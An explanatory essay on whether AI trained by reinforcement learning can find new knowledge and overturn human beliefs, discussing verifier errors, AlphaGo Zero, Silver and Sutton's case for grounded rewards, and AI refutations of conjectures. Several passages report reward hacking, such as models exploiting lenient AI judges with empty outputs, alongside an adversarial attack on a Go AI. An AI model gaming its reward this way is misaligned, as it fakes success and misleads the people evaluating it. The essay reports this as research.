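# Can an AI that corrects itself through reinforcement learning find new knowledge and overturn what people believe?

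## How reinforcement learning works and what it would mean to correct human knowledge

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. AI companies now use it heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes many steps of reasoning. Some researchers think a model that kept improving its reasoning this way might eventually find things no person knows and show that some of what people believe is wrong. Others think this would take experiments on the real world, or that present systems have no way to question what they learned from people. Much of the dispute depends on what the training does to a model and what would count as "correcting" people.

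### From human text to trial and error

The first stage of training produces a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict what comes next in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a note about the Gregorian calendar. The model is continuing the text as a web page rather than answering a question.

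The right name comes first because, in text that people wrote, the right name usually follows those words. If most writers had got the president wrong, the model would probably have got him wrong too. (This doesn't mean a base model holds only majority opinion. Human text also contains raw data, minority views and people correcting each other.)

Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of signal, a reward. Lambert's toy example is a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F without being given a rule for when to heat it. At each step it turns the heater on or off, and it earns 1 point if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. After many rounds it settles on heating the room when the room is cold.

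The score is called the reward. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt is right, and it can be an answer key, a program test, a proof checker, an experiment or a human judge. For a language model, an attempt is usually a whole written response, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Unlike the thermostat, the model starts with everything the base model learned.

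A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by RL, to write out a long line of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how to train one. The company trained a base model on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It rewarded correct final answers and a tidy format, but did not score the reasoning itself. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer, and it rechecked its steps more often.

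### The update, worked with numbers

The rule behind that result goes by the name of group relative policy optimization. For each question the model writes a group of attempts (DeepSeek used 16) and the verifier scores every one. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and an attempt with a negative advantage less likely.

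*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was asked for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The answer is 1/2, but one version of the model overlooked some cases and answered 2/9. Suppose a model attempts this question eight times. Two attempts give 1/2, two give 2/9, and the other four give various other wrong answers.

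With 1/2 in the answer key, two attempts earn 1 and six earn 0, so the mean is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it. The squares of those distances average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.1875, or 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, these figures depend on which version of the standard deviation is used. Dividing the sum of the squares by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

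This method reinforces every part of a successful response equally, including any mistake that happened to do no harm. DeepSeek's version caps how far one update can move the model and penalizes the model for straying from an earlier copy of itself, but neither the cap nor the penalty depends on whether the reasoning is sound.

The rarer a right answer is among the attempts, the more strongly training reinforces it. If only one attempt in eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore has to happen to produce a right answer before this training can strengthen it. This is why researchers argue over whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. They often study the question with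 pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

If the answer key in this example mistakenly listed 2/9, the same eight attempts would be scored differently. The two that gave 2/9 would get +1.73, and the other six, including the two correct ones, would get −0.58. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. With enough repetition, the model would answer 2/9 more and more reliably, and its measured score would rise because the verifier accepts that answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, makes the general point that the update amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

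A wrong key does this damage only if the model sometimes produces the wrong answer. If the key had listed 7/13, which none of the eight attempts gave, all of them would have scored zero and the question would have been wasted. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the harmful wrong labels "active" and the others "inactive". The most dangerous mistakes in a key are therefore the ones the model already tends to make, and a model trained on human text presumably tends to make many of the mistakes people make.

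Earlier studies had reported that models improve nearly as much when trained on wrong answers as on right ones, which would be surprising if the account above is correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind one such claim and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those and trained a model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all of which had wrong answers in the key. It ended up 8 to 10% less accurate than the same model trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It also collected far more reward during training than the model trained on correct answers, because the wrong answers had come from the same base model. Choosing between the two by reward alone would therefore have meant choosing the less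 accurate one.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another reason to doubt the positive results. Random and wrong rewards raised the test scores of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but barely helped a Llama model or made it worse. The paper attributes this to contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into the Qwen model's training text.

However, a model can improve for a while even on questions where its answer key is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained a model on a key in which half the answers were wrong. Early in training, its most common answer to the mislabelled questions became correct more often, at about the same pace as on the properly labelled ones. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so skill gained where the key is right carries over to where it is wrong. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled questions fell behind. Even this temporary improvement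 seems to depend on the key being right often enough.

### Human ratings and automatic checks

Language models get their rewards in two main ways. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response (a difference of 1 means about 73%). The language model then learns to produce responses that score highly.

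This works well for tone and helpfulness, where the goal is more or less to match people's preferences, but less well for truth. If every rater shares a mistaken belief, a response that contradicts it will tend to lose the comparison unless it changes the rater's mind.

The newer method replaces the rater with a program that compares the final answer with a key, runs the code against tests, or checks a proof. DeepSeek-AI used such checks for reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the task. Automatic checks also have flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe checkers that may reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2, and AI judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. In one experiment with an easily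 fooled AI judge, 94% of the model's outputs ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

An automatic check can also depend on people more than it seems to. An answer key records what people already believe, so an answer that matches it earns a point whether or not it is true. Tests and proof checkers are more independent, because people have to write the rules but don't have to know the answer. Lean, a program that checks every step of a suitably written proof, would accept a valid proof of a statement that every living mathematician thought was false, though a person still has to make sure that the statement as written means what they intended. Experiments are more independent still, because their results come from the world. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, call a reward based on such results "grounded" and argue that AI needs it to get past human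 knowledge.

### Revising an answer, improving a model, correcting people

People use "self-correction" for several things that can come apart completely.

A model can revise an answer without changing itself. Ye and colleagues show a response in which a small model calculates the side of a rectangle and gets zero. It then checks this result against the fact that a rectangle has a nonzero area, goes back to find the faulty step, and reaches the right answer. Because the model is unchanged, it may make the same mistake if asked again.

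A model can also improve through training that changes its parameters, as DeepSeek's did. Training can also target self-correction. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* reports that RL on a model's own attempts improved its self-correction by 15.6% on a set of mathematics problems. But the reward in that work came from comparing the answers with known correct ones. DeepSeek's model gained more than 60 percentage points on the AIME without correcting any human knowledge, because people already knew the answer to every question.

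Correcting people is different from a model correcting itself. The model must be right where people were wrong or had no answer, and people must be able to find out that it is right if the correction is to do any good. The model doesn't need to have revised anything or trained on the problem. A model could overturn a dozen beliefs without improving after its release, while another could improve for years and only get closer to what experts already think.

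### Four degrees of correcting people

Corrections also differ in how much people have to give up. The mildest kind settles an open question, where people had no answer or no agreed one. Even this goes beyond what companies usually show off their models on, which is competition problems. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) observes, these are puzzles with known answers. The same article reports that mathematicians were soon using AI to discover and prove new results, some of them on a par with work in professional journals. These results added to what people knew without requiring anyone to change their mind.

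The next kind of correction is refuting a conjecture that most experts believed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had refuted a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplify and check the proof, and write that "perhaps most experts believed" the conjecture. In July, Fortune (2026) covered the use of AI to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps built from polynomials.

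Such results refute conjectures, which are expectations rather than established knowledge, so it is too strong to say that AI has overturned mathematical knowledge. On Erdős's question, mathematicians had proved that the grid achieves its count and, in 1984, that no arrangement can have more than about n^(4/3) pairs. Both proofs still stand. The new result refuted a well-informed and widely shared guess about where the true maximum lay between those bounds. Experts were wrong, but they knew they had no proof.

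When an error is found in an accepted result, people have more to reconsider because they have been building on it. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same assumptions, and whose current opinions are common knowledge between them, cannot agree to disagree. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of a Fortune story, a proof-checking system from Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, called colleagues, who told him that it made sense and that Aumann knew it.

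Aaronson reports in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that Kominers and Axiom Math have since written out a proof of the theorem in Lean, so the flaw was a gap in the argument and the theorem still holds. This makes the finding less significant than the headline suggests. Showing that a theorem everybody had relied on was false would be a much bigger discovery. Both count as errors in an accepted result, so anyone who claims to have found one should say which kind they mean.

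The last degree is to replace a theory, as Einstein's account of gravity replaced Newton's. Such a theory has usually passed many tests, so a rival has to reproduce nearly all of its successes as well as explain where it fails. The rival may also need concepts that nobody has yet written down. In mathematics, according to Physics World, posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them, and creating whole new frameworks is highly creative work with no rules about what objects one may invent. Replacing a theory also fits the training method worst, because the score may have to wait for an experiment that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a verifier can score a conjecture 1 or 0 as soon as somebody supplies a proof or a counterexample.

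## The view that an AI must learn from the world to go beyond human knowledge

David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the best-known case that an AI needs contact with the world before it can correct people. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and co-wrote its standard textbook. Silver, once his student, helped lead Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that language models have gained a very wide range of skills by imitating people, but doubt that imitation alone can take AI past people in mathematics, science and other important fields. They think an AI has to act and learn from the results to do that.

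### From human data to grounded rewards

On this view, a model that learns to imitate human writing learns, at best, what people know, because people can only write down what they know or believe. A theorem nobody has proved isn't in the training data, and neither is a drug nobody has made. Silver and Sutton add that AI developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will.

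This seems right about imitation, but by itself it does little to show that an AI must learn from the world to go beyond human knowledge. Human knowledge has consequences that nobody has written down. For example, the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture wasn't in any text, and a model found it without any laboratory measurements.

Silver and Sutton expect a strong learner to outgrow any fixed recipe for producing training data, including one that has a model write the examples. They want data that keep improving as the learner does, and they think experience, meaning the record of what a system did and how its environment responded, has this property. For example, a chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. They also want the learning to continue for months or years, so that a system can pursue a distant goal and adjust as it goes, which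 a short conversation with a user doesn't allow.

The argument depends mostly on the kind of reward the AI learns from. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores a system's proposal before anyone has tried it. An expert who reads a cake recipe and gives it seven out of ten is prejudging it. If somebody eats the cake and reports that it was tasty, that report is a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a consequence of using the recipe.

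If training rewards only what looks good to an expert, the system can't learn a better method that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton write that this usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Expert commentators were sure that the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. If people had scored AlphaGo's moves with a thumbs up or down, as they often do for language models, they might well have trained it not to play that move.

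But the ceiling is probably higher than the example suggests. People often recognize a good answer they couldn't have produced, and a mathematician who reads a proof line by line can come to accept a conclusion she thought was false. Human judgement limits a system to what the judge can come to recognize. That may be far beyond what the judge already knows in mathematics, but it may not be in nutrition, where a person can't check advice by reading it carefully.

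Silver and Sutton then apply the argument to the past. Suppose somebody had trained an agent on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago. It might have explained a physical problem by the spirits that live in things. With the thought of 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, with that of 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and with that of 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking, they argue, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles in the light of the results. An agent that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge", no matter how sophisticated it is. (The list is a bit odd at its recent end. Physicists still use quantum mechanics, and nobody has overturned it.)

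Silver gave a simpler version in an interview that WIRED published on 27 April 2026. He imagined a language model in a world where everybody believes that the Earth is flat. If the model couldn't interact with that world, it would remain a flat-earther, even if it kept improving itself. A system that could investigate for itself might find out that everybody was wrong. According to rustj's *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver also said in the interview that he expected the next big advance to come from systems that learn through action, trial and error, and simulated experience.

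If the answer key has "flat", training would reinforce the mistake, just as it would reinforce 2/9 in the earlier probability example. But the case is less clear if the flat-earthers also wrote down what they saw. Aristotle argued that the Earth is round partly because it casts a curved shadow on the Moon during an eclipse, and partly because travellers see different stars as they go north or south. A model trained on text that included eclipse records and travellers' reports might detect that they don't fit a flat Earth. Someone has to make the observations, but it needn't be the model. Silver's conclusion follows if the texts contain people's beliefs without the observations that conflict with them, or if the training rewards the accepted answer regardless of those observations.

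### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games

The main evidence that a learner can surpass people in this way comes from board games. Even the famous 37th move against Lee came from a version of AlphaGo that had first studied human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves.

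AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position s, the network produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v between −1 and +1, which predicts whether the player to move will lose or win. The search then looks ahead 1,600 times before each move. Every look-ahead follows one line of play into the future, and at each position along the way it takes the move a with the largest value of

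Q(s,a) + k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value that the search has found so far after playing a. P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and the sum runs over every move b in the position. The constant k controls how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the network gives it a high probability and the search has seldom tried it, and the bonus shrinks as the search tries the move more. The search therefore begins with the moves that the network rates most probable and shifts towards those with high average values. When a look-ahead reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update Q for every move that led there.

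The share of look-aheads that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own because they take account of what happens several moves later. The program uses π to choose a move, then repeats the process for each side in turn until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, and the result z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this quantity, the loss:

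loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference between z and v is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The sum is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. The last part, with a small constant c, discourages very large parameters, which helps stop the network from memorizing particular games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70%, B 25% and C 5%. The search mostly explores A at first, but the few lines it tries after C go well, so it explores C more and more. By the end it has tried A 320 times, B 80 times and C 1,200 times, which makes π 20%, 5% and 75%. The sum in the loss is then 2.39, and would drop to 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched π exactly. If the network had also valued the position at −0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared difference would add (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. Training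 reduces both terms, so in similar positions the network will give C more than 5% and give the position a higher value. The next search uses this improved network, so it looks ahead more accurately and produces an even better target.

This is a richer signal than the one DeepSeek used for its reasoning model, which learned nothing from a question if it got every attempt wrong. AlphaGo Zero gets a better set of move probabilities to train towards on every turn, even in a game it loses. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that a move the network rated as very unlikely still has a chance of being explored.

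After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The team also made a comparison that bears more directly on Silver and Sutton's argument, by training a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's ever did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player, beating it within the first 24 hours of its own training.

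AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and then abandoned some of them for variations that professionals didn't know. (It was oddly slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn about almost at once.)

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program whose developers had built in a lot of human chess knowledge, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It did this while examining about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after about four hours of training, but that figure somewhat understates the training involved, because 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games at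 the same time. The whole chess run used 44 million games.

### What human players learned from the programs

A program that plays better than people corrects them only if they learn something from it. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero's strategies changed how people play, and two studies give some idea of how much.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move the program would have made. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. The comparison used 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 for each human move.

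They found that professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also became more likely to make moves absent from earlier records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Before that, departing from established practice didn't reliably lead to better decisions.

This is good evidence that human play improved, but weaker evidence about why. Every professional gained access to the programs at around the same time, so there is no comparable group that went without them. The result also can't fully separate understanding from memory, because a player may have worked out a move that is new to the records or remembered it from a program. Even so, some established judgements clearly changed. Go teachers used to discourage invading a corner early in the game at the 3-3 point, but professionals took it up after the programs played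 it often.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people concepts found in AlphaZero's chess network. They compared the network's internal activity for lines of play that the search preferred with its activity for lines that the search rejected, and treated a consistent difference as a candidate concept. Most candidates were of no use to a human player, so the researchers tested them in two ways. They checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on example positions for the concept, would start to choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also checked whether the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

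Four leading grandmasters then worked through positions based on the remaining concepts. They first chose moves without help, then saw AlphaZero's choices and the lines of play behind them, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study had four players, a few dozen positions each and no control group, so it can't reliably estimate how much a grandmaster would usually gain. It also counts a move as right when it matches AlphaZero's, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players. The study does make it plausible that people can learn some of a program's knowledge and use it on new problems. Chess experts still had something to learn from AlphaZero after centuries of study, though it had never seen a human game.

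### Why a board game is an easy case

But games suit this method almost perfectly. AlphaZero can compute exactly which position will follow any move, so it can look many moves ahead without getting the rules wrong. The verifier is perfect too, because the rules determine who has won, and checking is free and takes seconds. A medical researcher has neither advantage, because nobody can list everything a new drug will do in the body, and finding out whether it helps can take years.

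The games research addresses only part of this difficulty. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, became better than people at many games without being given the rules. It learned to predict what would follow from its moves. But it still learned in environments that gave an exact score and let it play without limit. AlphaZero played 44 million chess games, and the same number of physical experiments, at one a minute, would take about 84 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that experiments take time, but they also see a safety benefit in this, since it may limit how fast an AI could improve itself.

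Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning didn't move beyond closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward to open-ended ones with many rewards that seem poorly defined. Most of the field switched to language models because they could handle that variety. Silver and Sutton think the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself when it switched, and they want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

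Even in a closed game, a perfect verifier doesn't guarantee that a learner will find its own mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned mainly by self-play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, whose danger KataGo failed to detect, and then capturing the group. The attacker otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. KataGo had played millions of games under rules that would have punished this mistake every time, but its opponent was always a copy of itself, which didn't use this attack. Contact with reality corrects the errors that a learner's experience exposes. A shared blind spot can survive a great deal of experience, which weakens the hope that grounded rewards will remove inherited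 errors more or less automatically.

### Their answer for open-ended problems

Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of things to measure, such as exam results, energy use, error rates, profit, crop yields and carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement would suit an assistant that serves many purposes, so they propose a reward that adapts to the user. A separate neural network would take the system's interactions with the user and the environment as input and turn them into one number. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken if the user wanted to get fitter, or use exam results if the user were learning Spanish.

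The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use those reports to gradually adjust how it chose and combined the measurements. Meanwhile, the assistant would learn to do better on those measurements. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of independent learning.

This is a sensible design for an assistant, and it answers much of the objection that real-world goals don't come with a score. It is less convincing as a way to overturn mistaken beliefs, because someone still has to know which measurements reflect what matters. Steps and sleep can improve while a disease goes unnoticed, and a system rewarded for exam results may teach to the exam. This is the same problem of reward hacking, but with a flawed measurement instead of a flawed answer key. Silver and Sutton propose correcting the reward when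 people show concern about where it is leading, though they admit that this doesn't guarantee a perfect match with what people want.

The remedy also lets human opinion back in at the top level, through user feedback. Imagine a user in Silver's flat-earth world who asks for help with navigation. If she reports whether her ship arrived, the reward stays grounded. But if she rates the explanation instead, and round-Earth explanations annoy her, her ratings will push the system towards flat-Earth ones. In ordinary use, people will surely mix reports of what happened to them with opinions of the system's ideas.

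Silver and Sutton's suggestion that an agent build a world model seems more promising for this purpose. The model predicts what the agent's actions will cause, and the agent keeps correcting it when the predictions fail. Whether a prediction fails doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The flat-earther's navigation system would keep misjudging long voyages, which would give it a reason to change its picture of the Earth even if every user liked the old one. Such errors are evidence that the accepted view is wrong somewhere, but they don't guarantee a better theory, since a system can often patch a bad one until its predictions improve.

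The strongest example for this view outside games is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. It started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to score them. This is an impressive extension, but formal mathematics, like games, has exact rules and a near-perfect verifier, so AlphaProof shows the method working on a much larger closed problem rather than an open one.

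### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to put the argument into practice. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn reported at the time that it aims to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). This was the largest seed round, or first round of investment, that any European company had raised.

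The investment firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia calls the bet "genuinely contrarian" and its timeline uncertain. Google Cloud agreed in June to supply the computing power (PR Newswire, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission*, 2026). Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to build what it calls superlearners.

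In September the company added six people it calls cofounders, four of whom worked with Silver at DeepMind. Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. Kahn takes Oh's arrival as a sign that Ineffable will try to automate some of its own research. That would be an attempt to improve how the AI learns, not to give it better evidence about the world.

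The company's ambition also seems to go beyond what the essay defends. Kahn writes that purists such as Silver think an AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. The essay claims only that human data isn't enough, and AlphaProof benefited from starting with human proofs. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do better at Go by starting from nothing, but a Go program can recover everything it gave up by playing a few million more games. A system that discarded all of human chemistry to get rid of its errors would have to rediscover the parts that were correct, and no result from board games suggests that this would be easy.

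Simulations are an obvious source of experience for such a system because they are fast and safe, and Silver and Sutton include the strength of a material in a simulator among their grounded signals. But the people who write simulators build their own beliefs about the world into them. A system could use a materials simulator to find an alloy that nobody had thought of, but it couldn't learn from the simulator that the physics in the code is wrong. If the people of Silver's flat world built a simulator, its Earth would be flat, and a system could learn there for years without finding any evidence to the contrary.

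Sutton emphasizes the limits of simulation. He cofounded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes what they call the "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

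Silver could reply that a simulator doesn't have to be right about the world to be useful. It might teach a system how to explore, form a guess and design a test, and the system could then use those skills on real instruments. People do something similar when they train in a flight simulator. But IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* points out that researchers still design the environments, write the verifiers and define the tasks in most reinforcement learning. A system that had learned to investigate in those environments would still have to show that it could investigate the real world.

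## The view that reasoning over existing knowledge can be enough

In Silver's flat world, a model could have questioned the shape of the Earth if its training text had included eclipse records and travellers' reports. Supporters of a second view think that existing records could expose much human error in the same way. People have made so many observations and proved so many theorems that nobody has read more than a tiny part of them. A model that has read most of them might find new knowledge just by reasoning about what it has read. The case depends on three claims: the record holds connections that nobody has noticed, checking an idea is often easier than having it, and false statements tend to contradict other things in the record.

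### Connections that nobody has noticed

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example in 1986. One set of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have unusually thick blood. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The two sets hardly cited each other, and Swanson could find no paper that put the findings together, so he suggested fish oil as a treatment from reading alone. A small clinical trial later found that fish oil helped some patients tolerate cold, though not those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

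A great many such connections are possible. If human knowledge had only 1,000 specialities, they would form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Most of those pairs probably have no living expert in both specialities, but a language model has been trained on at least some text from every speciality.

A base model was trained on the same text, though, and base models aren't known for discoveries. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights*, Pachocki says the first stage of training gives a model a kind of internal map of reality, but one without any conscious structure or timeline. On this view, the base model already has most of the knowledge, and RL teaches it to look for what a problem needs.

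OpenAI researchers Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen explain the refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture along these lines in *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, a June 2026 episode of OpenAI's podcast. The model applied class field theory, a branch of number theory, to a question about arrangements of points. Some mathematicians had known that the two subjects might be connected, but very few people could have carried out the proof. The researchers hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics, and were testing it on a selection of Erdős's problems to find out how much it could do.

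Wu thinks people's expectations are part of the explanation. Expectations about how to solve a problem save a lot of time, but they are often wrong and leave blind spots. He sometimes broke a problem into smaller ones before giving it to a model, and found that this worked less well than asking the whole question because his way of dividing it wasn't the best.

Dan Roberts, who led OpenAI's Foundations of Reinforcement Learning team, made a related point on Matt Turck's podcast that month. He says in the opening, transcribed in the daily AI news digest *AI 行业热点* (2026), that the model was able to "assume it was false". He adds that going against the prevailing view like that takes strong conviction, because one has to persevere through a very long calculation.

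This fits what the training rewards. A model that only imitated mathematicians would presumably spend most of its effort trying to prove what they believed. A model rewarded for solving problems gets no reward for agreeing with them, and unlike a mathematician, it doesn't risk years of a career on a disproof that might fail. But the company's own staff gave this explanation after one success, and it doesn't show that the model generally doubts what it has read. Assuming that a conjecture is false is also a standard technique in mathematics, which a model can learn from textbooks.

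Connecting existing ideas may also have limits. Chen said the model's 125 pages of reasoning included some creative thoughts that didn't work out, while the final idea came more from combining things. He hasn't really seen an AI generate completely new ideas. Raileanu similarly says in *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, a conference talk on automating research, that current systems are good at varying and combining existing ideas but struggle to come up with their own research problems or make the conceptual leaps that groundbreaking discoveries need. Still, half a million pairs of specialities would leave a great deal to do without such leaps.

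### Checking an idea is often easier than having it

In 1769 Leonhard Euler made a conjecture that implied, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. It stood for almost two centuries. In 1966 two mathematicians used a computer to find this:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Anyone with a pencil can check this in a few minutes, without knowing how anybody found it.

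Where checking is this much easier than finding, a system can make progress even if most of its ideas are wrong. Suppose a model has 10,000 ideas, of which 100 are right, and a check accepts 99% of right ideas and 1% of wrong ones. The check will accept 99 right ideas and 99 wrong ones, which raises the share of right ideas from 1% to 50%. If a second check is just as accurate but makes different mistakes, about 98 right ideas and one wrong one will pass both. Training the model on those ideas would then make right ideas more common in the next round.

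It is important that the checks make different mistakes, because a model that checks its own work twice may well miss the same error both times. Experiments on models that generate their own rewards test how serious this problem is.

The model's proof addressed a question that had been open for 80 years. To check it, the OpenAI researchers first asked the model whether the proof was right, which Chen admits isn't always reliable, and then asked mathematicians at the company. One mathematician initially said the proof was definitely wrong, but after thinking about it for about a day, couldn't find a mistake and became more convinced. According to Chen, the model now solves the problem in almost half of its attempts if it has a lot of time to think.

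Fish oil is different because reading the right papers together produced the idea, but more reading couldn't have shown that patients' hands would stay warm. Swanson's suggestion remained a hypothesis until somebody ran a trial. In much of medicine and the other sciences, reasoning over existing knowledge is valuable for choosing the next experiment, but Silver and Sutton are right that the experiment is still necessary.

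### When the record contradicts itself

The claim about contradictions matters most for correcting what people believe, because it offers a way to find the errors. Two true statements can't contradict each other, but if someone works out enough of a false statement's consequences, they will often find one that contradicts a true statement. No person can compare every claim in geology with every claim in physics, but a model might compare a great many of them.

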